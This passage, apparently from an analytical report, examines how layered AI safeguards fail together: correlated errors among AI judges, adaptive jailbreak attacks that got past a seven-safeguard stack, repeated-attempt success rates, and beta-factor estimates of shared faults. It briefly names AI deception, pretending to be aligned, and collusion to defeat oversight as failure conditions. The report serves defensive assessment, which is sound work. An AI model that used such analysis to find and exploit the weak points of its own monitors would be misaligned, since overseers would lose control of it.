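It isn't clear why the judges miss the same actions. Some actions may be hard for any judge, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Yang scored each action's difficulty by how many layers outside the pair missed it, and compared actions of similar difficulty. Difficulty accounted for 31.8% to 61.8% of the excess joint failures, depending on which layers were used for the score and how referrals were counted. The rest could come from a weakness that the judges share or from difficulty that the score didn't capture. Disguised commands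 don't seem to be the explanation, because two judges missed actions with an encoded or indirect command together less often than they missed other actions together, although there were few actions with such commands.

An assessor can use the joint failure rate without knowing its cause if the deployed stack will face similar cases and use the same models, but neither condition is safe to assume. Nobody in Yang's test adapted the actions to get past the safeguards. Yang had asked for Claude Opus 5 as the judge, but the provider used Opus 4.8 for 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the switch was a field in the record that named the model.

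### Counting referrals to a human

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human, while the other judges referred between 2 and 17. Yang lists five conclusions that reversed depending on whether a referral counted as a catch or a miss.

| Conclusion | Referral counts as a catch | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| φ between GPT-5.5 and the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | at least 0.33 |
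| N for GPT-5.5 and another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Actions GPT-5.5 catches after the three Claude judges miss them | 21 | 13 |
| Comparisons in which rules and a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Some of these changes are differences of degree rather than reversals. But GPT-5.5 goes from being by far the best judge to about as good as Opus, which would affect which judge to buy. In every case, counting referrals as catches favours the judge that refers most.

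Whether a referral counts as a catch or a miss depends on what happens to it. If nobody reads it and the action goes ahead, it is a miss. If a human reads it, that person is another layer with their own failure rate. With a reviewer who misses 30% of dangerous actions, GPT-5.5's failure rate would be (8 + 0.3 × 47) / 560, or 3.9%. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so anyone who publishes a figure that counts referrals as catches is assuming a perfect reviewer.

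### Why false alarms add up

If any layer can block a case, harm gets through only when every layer fails, but a single mistaken layer is enough to block a harmless case. With false alarm rates f₁, f₂ and so on, independent layers block a harmless case with probability

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…

For small rates, this is close to their sum. Dependence can reduce it, because layers that flag the same harmless cases block fewer in total.

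In Yang's test, Opus wrongly blocked or flagged 16 of the 379 harmless actions, Haiku 18 and Sonnet 4. A stack of all three would have wrongly blocked or flagged between 18 and 38 of them, or 4.7% to 10%. On a service where one request in 10,000 is harmful, a false alarm rate of 10% means blocking about 1,000 harmless requests for every harmful one that arrives.

A joint test should therefore include a separate set of harmless cases and count how many are blocked by at least one layer. Otherwise a layer may look better than it is. When Yang repeated the test, the older version of Sonnet missed far fewer dangerous actions than the newer one, but it also raised 76 false alarms, compared with 4 for the newer one.

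### Correlated errors across language models

Researchers have found similar dependence between language models on many other tasks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and those of 71 models to another 14,042. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one, compared with 13% and 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

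To calculate the chance of joint failure, an assessor needs to know how often the second layer fails when the first has failed. These percentages can't be used for that, because they describe which mistake two models make when both are wrong, and a filter that has to block or allow a harmful request can be wrong in only one way.

More capable models may share more of their mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, even though their score removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. When nine models graded other models' answers, they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. A language model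 that grades a joint test may therefore overlook some of the failures that the layers share.

Recent AI judges also tend to make errors together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as expected under independence, and the average φ between them was 0.56. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, they were right only 71% of the time, and the average φ was 0.60.

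In the first dataset, the average φ between a leading model and a small open-weight model was only 0.07. By a rough calculation, two judges that each err 8% of the time with a φ of 0.56 err together 4.8% of the time. Replacing one of them with a much weaker judge that errs 34% of the time would lower the joint error rate to 3.6% if φ were 0.07. The weaker judge would probably raise more false alarms, though.

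Choosing models from different companies doesn't ensure a low φ. On a fact-checking task in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma judge and a Qwen judge shared more errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

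Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine judges from seven model families decide how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independence predicts fewer than one. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed, so some of these errors may be defensible readings. Kohli summarises the panel with a formula for the effective number of votes:

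k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average φ between them. With nine judges and an average of 0.39, the result is 2.18. This describes how much an average of the votes gains from having nine judges, and it isn't the same as N, which describes how often all of them fail. Calculating N from the judges' error rates and the 51 joint errors gives about 2.6.

Tests of pairs can miss dependence among larger groups. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%, with an interval from 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair predicted that all 67 would fail on only 2.3% of problems.

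Shared failures may also be concentrated in a few cases. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 200 radiology questions to 34 models. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 53% and 97% of the models gave a wrong answer that could seriously harm a patient. A stack of safeguards can do well on nearly every case and still provide almost no protection on a few.

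When models make correlated errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model, but extra layers can still help a stack in which any layer can block. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. All 15 models were wrong together on only 1.6% of questions.

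Of these tests, the one in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) most closely resembles a set of trained refusals. Of 6,000 prompts given to seven models, 509 led at least one model to respond harmfully, and 18 led all seven to do so. Even 18 shared failures indicate strong dependence, because the models responded harmfully only 3.7% of the time on average, and seven independent models with that rate would almost certainly not have failed together on any of the prompts. From these figures, N is at most 1.8. If all the harmful responses came from the 53% of prompts labeled malicious, the limit rises to about 1.9. In both cases, the seven models together provide less protection than two independent layers would.

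## When an attacker chooses the case

A joint failure rate is an average over a mix of cases. Yang's test, for example, used a fixed collection of dangerous actions that nobody had adapted to get past the safeguards. An *adaptive attacker* changes their approach in response to the safeguards, which changes the mix. Before applying an average rate, an assessor therefore has to decide whether the people sending the cases can choose them. If they can, the relevant figure is the failure rate on the worst case within their reach.

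### The worst reachable case

Suppose two layers face three types of harmful request and fail independently within each type. All the figures are illustrative.

| Type of request | Share of usual traffic | First layer misses | Second layer misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| common | 90% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| less common | 9% | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| rare | 1% | 50% | 60% | 30% |

In ordinary traffic, the layers miss 5.9% and 5.6% of requests, and multiplying these rates gives an estimated joint failure rate of 0.33%. The actual rate is 0.57%, which a large representative test would reveal. But an attacker who sends only the rare type of request gets through 30% of the time, 53 times the actual rate in ordinary traffic.

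The best layer's failure rate doesn't cap this attacker's success rate either. The joint failure rate can't exceed the best layer's rate when both are measured on the same mix of cases. But the second layer's 5.6% failure rate is for usual traffic, and that layer misses 60% of the rare type.

A persistent attacker can succeed more than 30% of the time. If both layers are filters that always give the same verdict on the same text, 30% of the rare requests get past both, and anyone who finds one of them can reuse it and succeed every time. The risk then depends on whether such a request exists and whether an attacker has the time, money and knowledge to find it. If none exists, the filters will stop every attacker, even if each misses a fifth of all requests. An attacker who knows one will get through even if each filter misses only one request in a million.

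Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply difficulty functions to pairs of intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of an attack. They advise measuring detectors on each category of attack, not on an average mix, because attackers control how often each kind arrives. They use "tailored diversity" to mean choosing layers that cover one another's weaknesses.

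Suppose the developer in the example can add one more layer, either a general filter or a specialised one. The general filter misses 10% of every type, and the specialised filter misses 5% of the rare type and 50% of every other type. Within each type, both filters fail independently of the existing layers.

| Added layer | Joint failure in usual traffic | Joint failure on the worst type |
|---|---|---|
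| none | 0.57% | 30% |
| general filter | 0.06% | 3% |
| specialised filter | 0.15% | 1.5% |

The specialised filter misses about half of all requests when tested alone, but it is better than the general filter against an attacker who chooses the type of request. The general filter is better for ordinary traffic.

When there is no good reason to assume that the layers fail independently within each type, Littlewood and Strigini apply the best-layer limit to each type separately. For the original two layers, this gives a limit of 2.75% in usual traffic and 50% for an attacker who sends only the rare type. The table covers only the types that somebody has thought of, and an attacker may find another.

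### Probability and deliberate attacks

Some security specialists object that probability doesn't apply to attacks, because attackers act deliberately. Littlewood and Strigini reply that a system's owner still doesn't know when the next successful attack will come or what form it will take. They argue that probability can describe that uncertainty, although for one-off events it has to mean strength of belief. They accept that past data will be almost useless for some threats, such as a single attack by a hostile government.

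The same set of defences can give very different protection against different threats. For example, the internet's naming system has 13 root servers, any one of which was meant to be able to keep the service running. Fires and hardware faults at separate sites are close to independent, so the chance that they disable all 13 servers together is negligible. An attacker who has to guess a different password for each server needs about 13 times the effort of guessing one. But if all the servers have the same hidden flaw, breaking into 13 takes hardly more work than breaking into one. And if corrupting one server is enough to corrupt the whole system, the attacker can succeed by breaking into any of the 13.

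Multiplying failure rates can be misleading when an attacker works through the layers on purpose, as the passwords show. Thirteen independent layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together in one of every ten trillion cases, but guessing thirteen passwords takes only thirteen times as long as guessing one.

After the magazine Foom reported on Dung and Mai's paper, a commenter argued that correlation between failures doesn't matter when an intelligent adversary can make normally unrelated failures happen together, and the article's author accepted the criticism. This is a good objection to correlations measured on ordinary traffic. But an attacker can make two layers fail together only if some case defeats both, so whether the layers' weaknesses overlap still matters a great deal.

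### Repeated attempts

Suppose attackers succeed on 1 in 10,000 attempts on average. If every attempt has that chance, independently of the others, someone who makes 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But the average would be the same if one attacker in 10,000 always succeeded and the rest never did. A randomly chosen attacker's chance of success would then stay at 1 in 10,000 however many attempts they made. The table also shows a case between these two.

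| How the average of 1 in 10,000 arises | Success within 1 attempt | Within 100 | Within 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| every attempt has the same chance | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1 attacker in 100 succeeds on 1% of attempts, the rest never | 0.01% | 0.63% | 1.0% |
| 1 attacker in 10,000 always succeeds, the rest never | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The last row isn't necessarily the safest. Suppose serious harm requires 50 harmful answers. If every attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, an attacker can expect one answer from 10,000 attempts and has practically no chance of getting 50. If instead one attacker in 10,000 always succeeds, that person has 50 answers after 50 attempts. They might also post their trick online, and then everyone who reads it will always succeed until the developer fixes it.

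Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, calculate, as in the first row, that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% after 90 attempts. They caution that this calculation may not describe adaptive attacks or requests that differ in difficulty.

They also warn that checking many responses for at least one harmful one can amplify a grader's false positives. By the same calculation, a grader that wrongly marks 1% of safe responses as harmful would produce a success rate of about 60% after 90 attempts, even for a model that never gave a harmful answer.

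Requests differ in difficulty. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a beta distribution to describe how the chance of success varies across requests. In an illustrative case with a = 0.1 and b = 9.9, the average chance is 1% per attempt, but attackers get answers to only 22% of requests within 100 attempts and 37% within 1,000. If every request had a 1% chance per attempt, these figures would be 63% and nearly 100%.

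Using 100 attempts at each request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that comparing attacks on a single attempt can mislead, since one attack succeeded less often than another with one attempt but more often with 15.

An attacker who would accept an answer to any of several requests will concentrate on the easiest. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls the highest success chance among a set of prompts the "worst-query risk". Suppose 999 of 1,000 test prompts never produce a harmful answer, and the other produces one 10% of the time. The average chance is again 1 in 10,000, and a test that runs each prompt once has a 90% chance of finding nothing. But someone who knows which prompt works needs only 44 attempts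 for a 99% chance of getting a harmful answer.

To find such prompts before deployment, Jones and colleagues estimate each test prompt's chance of producing the harmful behaviour and extrapolate from the ten highest. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the simulated attackers did not adapt, and the test prompts came from the same source as the ones being forecast. A real attacker may therefore find a prompt that works better than forecast.

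### Seven safeguards under attack

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Abrar Alotaibi and Moataz Ahmed put seven safeguards around two older open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. They then ran automated attacks that adapted to the safeguards and tried to elicit 100 harmful behaviours. One safeguard was a guard model, which judges both requests and answers. The others were simpler, such as text filters and probes that read the model's internal activations.

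They measured whether the safeguards are vulnerable on the same behaviours, whether the safeguards fail on the same prompt, and how often attacks on the whole stack succeed. An assessor can't infer one of these from another. For example, attackers might get the same behaviour past each of two filters, but only with prompts that the other filter would have caught.

Repeated attacks on an unprotected model tend to succeed on the same behaviours, so Alotaibi and Ahmed needed a baseline to judge whether two safeguards were vulnerable on the same ones. On Vicuna, the correlation between two attack runs on the unprotected model averaged 0.62. Correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, and none was distinguishable from the baseline. Most of the correlation reflected how easy each behaviour was to obtain without safeguards. The safeguards' failures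 were not independent, but the experiment gives no evidence that any particular pair shared a weakness, even though the 0.65 alone might have suggested that those two safeguards were near-substitutes.

They also ran 800 attack prompts past all seven safeguards. The guard model blocked 786, but two safeguards blocked none and two more blocked only 7 and 30. These four almost always failed together, but only because they blocked almost nothing.

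A high block rate can also exaggerate a safeguard's value. On Llama-2, one probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but hardly changed which attacks succeeded, because most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. An assessor can detect this by running the same prompts with no safeguard in place.

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the assembled stack. To estimate how many attacks would succeed, they counted the behaviours on which every safeguard had failed when attacked separately. They also counted the harmless requests that at least one safeguard refused when tested alone.

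| | Estimate from separate tests | Measured on the assembled stack |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success, six safeguards without the guard model (Vicuna) | 47% | 57% |
| Attack success, the same six types of safeguard (Llama-2) | 1.3% | 6.3% |
| Attack success, all seven safeguards (Vicuna) | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Harmless requests refused, all seven safeguards (Vicuna) | 60% | 83% |

The estimate of attack success was too low in every comparison with enough data to show a difference, including four pairs of safeguards for which it was 7 to 9 percentage points too low. The comparison for all seven safeguards had too few successful attacks to be informative.

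Multiplying the six success rates on Vicuna would have given a much worse estimate, about 14% against the measured 57%. Much of this error comes from counting the model's own resistance six times, since even the unprotected model withstood 26% of the attacks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gaps in the table to interactions between the safeguards, but chance may explain much of the gap in attack success. With a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62, two separate runs against the unprotected model would both succeed on about 67% of behaviours. Combining separate runs therefore lowers the estimate by seven points even without safeguards. Whatever the cause, an assessor who relied on this method would have thought the stack safer than it was.

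Interactions between safeguards are a more convincing explanation for the false refusals. The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that no safeguard refused on its own. Two of the safeguards change the model's instructions or its input, which could cause refusals that neither would cause alone.

The guard model was by far the strongest layer on Vicuna, reducing attack success from 74% to 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second family of automated attack, which typically evaluated 24 candidate prompts per behaviour, compared with 720 for the first. The second attack did much worse against the other safeguards but got past the guard model 19% of the time. An attacker who could use both attacks would have succeeded 21% of the time. Any estimate for the stack based on the 3% figure would have been unreliable once the second attack appeared.

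These results come from two small models, one set of behaviours and single-message attacks, so the percentages may not apply to current commercial systems. The method is also of little use for strong safeguards, because a layer that rarely fails produces too few failures to compare. Grading introduced error too. A human annotator, who was one of the authors, agreed with the automated grader only 79% of the time, even on responses where the grader's repeated judgements all agreed. Other researchers have also defeated complete safeguard pipelines, so the general problem is not limited to this stack.

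### Many weak layers or one strong one

In the Effective Altruism Forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) argues that if a capable attacker can get past every ordinary layer, a developer might do better to build one strong layer instead. An intelligent adversary can look for the weakest point of each layer, and a sufficiently capable one may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. The post's example is a state-level hacker, whom no number of consumer firewalls and antivirus programs would stop. Extra layers also make a system more complicated, so its designers are more likely to overlook a mistake.

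A commenter called zeshen replied that safety engineers want more than one barrier because even a great one may fail, so they don't treat defence in depth as a choice between many leaky layers and one good one. OscarD answered that resources are limited, so a developer still has to choose between a few stronger layers and a larger number of weaker ones.

An example illustrates the choice between ten weak layers and one strong layer. Ordinary attackers get past each weak layer 30% of the time and the strong layer 0.1% of the time. One attacker in 1,000 is an expert, who gets past each weak layer 95% of the time and the strong one 5%. For any given attacker, the layers fail independently.

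| Stack | Ordinary attacker succeeds | Expert succeeds | Average over all attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten weak layers | 0.0006% | 60% | 0.06% |
| one strong layer | 0.1% | 5% | 0.1% |
| all eleven layers | under 0.0001% | 3% | 0.003% |

The ten weak layers have the lower average failure rate, but an expert is twelve times as likely to get past them as past the strong layer. The strong layer would be the better choice if only experts could use the answers to do serious harm, but the weak layers might be better if anyone could. The last row supports zeshen's view that having a strong layer is no reason to leave out others, provided the developer can afford them and users can tolerate the false refusals.

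The developer also has to know that the strong layer really is strong. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model would have looked like an excellent single defence after the first attack, but the second attack got past it about six times as often. This uncertainty is a reason to keep some layers that work differently, even if they are weaker.

Weak layers can also help without stopping an attack. OscarD acknowledges that they may delay an attacker, reveal that an attack is under way or make it more expensive. Suppose an attacker succeeds on 1% of attempts and so needs 100 on average. If the company bans an account after five blocked requests, and getting a new account takes a day, those attempts will take about 20 days. An estimate made by multiplying the layers' failure rates would leave out this delay, because the ban doesn't block any individual request.

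In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose measuring safeguards by the time and effort needed to evade them. Testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many answers they get and how long it takes. If a tester does something that would have led to a ban, the developer adds the time needed to get another account, as estimated by a separate group of testers. The developer can then compare the total with the time real attackers would be willing to spend.

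Bans triggered by blocked requests don't stop an attacker whose method works every time. The developer has to discover the method and fix the weakness before the attacker can finish. Clymer and colleagues simulate a deployment in which the safeguards suddenly stop working. The risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level because attackers need a long time to carry out their plans, so a developer who can always respond within one month has time to act. These numbers are only examples, and the paper describes the model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. It also says the approach is hard to justify if an attacker could cause serious harm with a few requests or before the developer can respond.

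## Judging shared weaknesses when joint tests are not possible

Assessors can't test some layers together. For example, a developer may plan to keep next year's model safe through its training, an AI monitor and an outside board that can veto its release. But the model doesn't exist yet, and the board may only ever make a handful of decisions. An assessor who still needs an estimate has to consider why each layer would fail and how many of those causes the layers share.

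The assessor lists the conditions under which each layer would fail, marks those that more than one layer shares, and estimates what fraction of failures the shared conditions cause. The assessor then varies that fraction to see how much the estimated probability of joint failure changes.

In this example, the training fails if the model learns to behave well only during tests. The monitor fails if its developer built it from the same model and it misses the same things. The board fails if the evidence it sees is misleading. A model that behaves well only during tests produces misleading evidence, so that condition makes both the training and the board fail.

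### Seven techniques and seven conditions

Dung and Mai carried out the first two steps for seven AI safety techniques. Three correct a model with feedback from people, from another AI, or from a supervisor weaker than the model (*weak-to-strong generalisation*). In *debate*, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. *Representation engineering* finds and changes the internal activity linked to traits such as honesty. *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. In *iterated amplification*, a person splits hard tasks into pieces for weaker AIs, and the combined results train a stronger one.

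The conditions that might make a technique fail are:

- **cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for it;
- **capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps;
- **deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in their development;
- **collusion:** AI systems work together to defeat oversight;
- **spread:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas;
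- **evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
- **generalisation:** what a model learned in alignment training leads to dangerous behaviour in new situations.

In the table, "yes" means a non-negligible chance that the technique fails under that condition.

| Technique | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Spread | Evaluation | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
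| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

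The three feedback techniques fit most easily into current training methods, and they share nearly all their failure conditions. AI feedback and weak-to-strong have identical rows. Deception or a sudden jump in capability could defeat all three techniques, even if a developer used them together as separate layers.

Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because generalisation is the only condition the table marks for both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, though they say it is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

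The text and table of the 2025 preprint disagree in places. The table doesn't count deception and collusion as failure conditions for iterated amplification, but according to the text, AIs working on different subtasks may be prone to both. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure conditions instead of two. That is more than representation engineering has, although the paper recommends iterated amplification partly for having so few. The text also counts capability as a failure condition for Scientist AI, but the table marks it "unclear". Dung and Mai published the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026, so these entries are worth checking in that version before use.

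Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain" and say that neither list is complete. They also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance, which they consider promising layers because these differ so much from training techniques.

The table can't give probabilities, so for each shared condition the assessor also needs the chance that it arises and the chance that all the layers then fail. Suppose one pair of techniques shares five conditions, each with a 0.1% chance of arising, and another pair shares one condition with a 20% chance. If a shared condition always defeats both techniques, the first pair fails together for a shared reason at most 0.5% of the time and the second 20% of the time, even though the second pair shares fewer conditions.

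### Tracing where the layers came from

Dung and Mai's conditions are mostly about how future AI might turn out. For layers that already exist, an assessor can look for shared weaknesses by tracing each layer's origins. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Mohamed Chahine Ghanem lists six things that AI models may share when they write, defend and attack the same software, and the list also works for safeguards.

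| What two layers may share | What may go wrong in both | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| data | the same idea of what is normal, or the same poisoned examples | ask how far the training data overlap; plant traceable examples in public sources |
| model lineage | the same adversarial inputs work; the errors are nearly identical | compare errors on cases with known flaws |
| training procedure and vendor | similar refusal habits; favouring their own output when judging | compare vendors; hide who wrote each answer |
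| tools and context | one prompt injection or configuration flaw affects both | audit the configuration; plant harmless injections |
| verification method | a trained checker misses what a trained model gets wrong | compare misses for each type of fault |
| what the check is made against | an error in the specification passes every check | have the owner of the requirement review it |

A second model from a different vendor has a different training procedure and perhaps a different lineage, but the two models will usually still share a lot of training data. A fixed rule or a mathematical proof uses a different verification method altogether, so it can catch faults that trained checkers miss, but only faults of the types it covers.

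Institutional checks can share origins in the same way. Ghanem points out that two organisations can have separate technology, management and finances, as one verification standard requires, and still license the same model. If the outside board used the developer's model to summarise the evidence, it might miss whatever the model leaves out. A person who reads an AI's verdict before forming a view isn't independent of it either.

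Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured whether the three software roles fail together, and suggests a way to measure this. The tester divides the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws planted independently. If, for example, a checker misses 30% of the builder's flaws and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3, and multiplying the separate rates would make the pair look three times safer than it is.

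Chemical engineers apply a stricter rule. They give a safeguard credit as an *independent protection layer* only if it can be audited and can prevent the accident by itself, regardless of what started the accident and whether the other layers have failed. An AI monitor that reads only the conversations an input classifier has flagged would not qualify as a second layer, because it never receives the ones the classifier misses.

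Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, makes a similar distinction for particle accelerators. Two barriers are redundant if either can do the job, but they may still depend on the same sensor, power supply, software process or maintenance procedure. Assessors of AI safeguards can similarly ask whether the layers read the same log, run on the same server or get their updates from the same team.

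### The beta factor

Reliability engineers often summarise all the shared causes in one number. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, define the *beta factor*, β, as the fraction of a component's failures that result in a common-cause failure. The rest are independent. If two layers each have failure rate p, and a common cause always defeats both, their joint failure rate is about

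βp + ((1 − β)p)².

Suppose each layer fails 1% of the time and β, the share of those failures that come from common causes, is 10%. Common causes then defeat both layers 0.1% of the time. Each layer also fails independently 0.9% of the time, so independent failures coincide 0.0081% of the time. The total is about 0.11%, roughly eleven times the 0.01% estimate from multiplying the two failure rates. More than 90% of the joint failures come from common causes.

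Adding a third layer of the same kind would reduce joint failure only from 0.108% to 0.100%, while the product estimate would fall to 0.0001%. The model may overestimate joint failure here, because some causes would defeat two of the layers but not the third.

The same β matters much less for weak layers. If each layer fails 10% of the time, a β of 10% gives a joint failure rate of 1.8%, less than twice the product estimate of 1%.

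For layers with different failure rates, it is simpler to estimate the probability of a common cause directly. Sakharov gives the formula

q + (1 − q)q₁q₂,

where q is the probability that a common cause defeats both layers, and q₁ and q₂ are their failure rates when it doesn't. With illustrative values of 0.1% for q, 1% for q₁ and 30% for q₂, joint failure is 0.40%. Sakharov presents the formula as an illustration and points out that when q₁ and q₂ are small, even a small q can account for most of the risk.

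### Where the values come from

Industrial values of β come from failure records and expert judgement. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and discussed the failures with the people who ran the equipment. They suggested values from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers. The handbook that the industry had been using gave 5% to 7%, based mostly on expert judgement and figures from the nuclear industry, so many reliability calculations had probably been too optimistic.

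An average can also be wrong for a particular site. Some installations had no common-cause failures in certain types of equipment, while others had far more than average.

Published defaults may be even lower. According to exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 lists 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics and 1% to 10% for field equipment. Every value Hauge and colleagues suggested is above both ranges.

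Engineers can also estimate β by scoring a design. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), on digital control systems in nuclear plants, describes a method by Humphreys with eight categories graded from A to E. The assessor adds up the points for the grades and divides by 51,000 to get β. Straight As, the worst result, give 30%, and straight Es give 0.1%. The method is simple and more structured than a guess, but someone had to decide how many points each grade is worth, and those points were meant for industrial equipment.

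AI safeguards have no established values of this kind. Calculating one would require records from many safeguard stacks, showing which layers failed on each case and why. Developers also replace their models so often that these records would soon be out of date.

The few available joint tests have produced very different results. In Yang's test, the joint misses correspond to a β of about 46% for the Claude Haiku and Claude Opus judges, and roughly zero for the rule layer and Opus. A single default value for AI layers would have been badly wrong for at least one of these pairs. An assessor who uses the oil industry's value of 10% should label it an assumption.

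### Using a range

When nobody can defend a single value, the assessor can use a range of values in the calculation. Troffaes and colleagues do this with the *alpha-factor model*, which is related to the beta factor and estimates the fraction of failure events that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. It can therefore represent a cause that defeats two layers out of three. It also suits the usual situation, in which analysts have plenty of data on single components and very little on joint failures.

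The analyst starts with an expected fraction t for each kind of event, or a range for it, and decides how many observations that belief is worth, s. After N failure events, n of them of the kind in question, the updated estimate is

(n + st) / (N + s).

Troffaes and colleagues also let s vary. They set its upper value to the number of single failures that would halve the analyst's highest estimate for joint failures. In the earlier four-component example, they start from an expected fraction of 0.5% and let s run from 1 to 10. The expected fraction of failures involving all four components is then between 0.014% and 0.11%. This eightfold range shows how weakly the data constrain the estimate for an event that has never happened.

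A second example, with invented but realistic numbers, shows how a few recorded joint failures can narrow the range. Two power lines supply a group of customers, who lose power only if both fail. In 12 years there were 11 failures, three of which disabled both lines. Judging by national statistics, 10% to 20% of failures are joint. Combining the two sources gives 0.19 to 0.24 joint failures a year. Without any joint failures to count, an assessor of AI layers will usually have to report a much wider range.

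The table shows the effect of β on the two layers that each fail 1% of the time.

| β | Joint failure | Compared with the product estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | the same |
| 1% | 0.02% | 2 times |
| 10% | 0.11% | 11 times |
| 20% | 0.21% | 21 times |
| 50% | 0.50% | 50 times |

It may be easier to work backwards from the decision. If the developer will accept a joint failure rate of 0.1%, β has to be below about 9%. The assessor then only has to judge whether there is a good argument that β is below 9%. That argument would be hard to make for two filters built on one model. If the limit were 1%, the two layers would meet it whatever β was, because neither fails more than 1% of the time.

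The range also matters less if any single failure is enough for harm. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose such a design for AI agents, in which each layer checks something different and all must work to prevent harm. They warn that layers run by the same language model could fail together. Using different models would only partly prevent this, because leading models share much of their training data and every layer examines the same plan. Even so, if each of three layers fails 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is between 1% and 3%, however their failures overlap.

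### Introducing a shared fault on purpose

An assessor who can't run a representative joint test may still be able to create one shared fault and see which layers it defeats. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) simulated this for groups of AI reviewers that vote on risky actions, such as deleting a database. The study generated 1,000 scenarios, 450 of them unsafe, and introduced faults such as stale monitoring data, corrupted documents and broken tools. The table shows how often the group approved an unsafe action when a fault was active.

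| Three reviewers | Two must approve | All three must approve |
|---|---|---|
| same model, same evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| different models, same evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| same model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.11% |
| different models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.06% |

When there was no fault, every group approved fewer than 1% of unsafe actions. The last column matches a stack in which any layer can block an action. In that column, giving the reviewers separate evidence made joint failure several hundred times less likely, but giving them different models barely changed it.

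Adding reviewers didn't help either. In a related simulation, one reviewer with corrupted evidence approved 96% of unsafe actions, a majority vote of three approved 99.6%, and majority votes of five and seven approved all of them.

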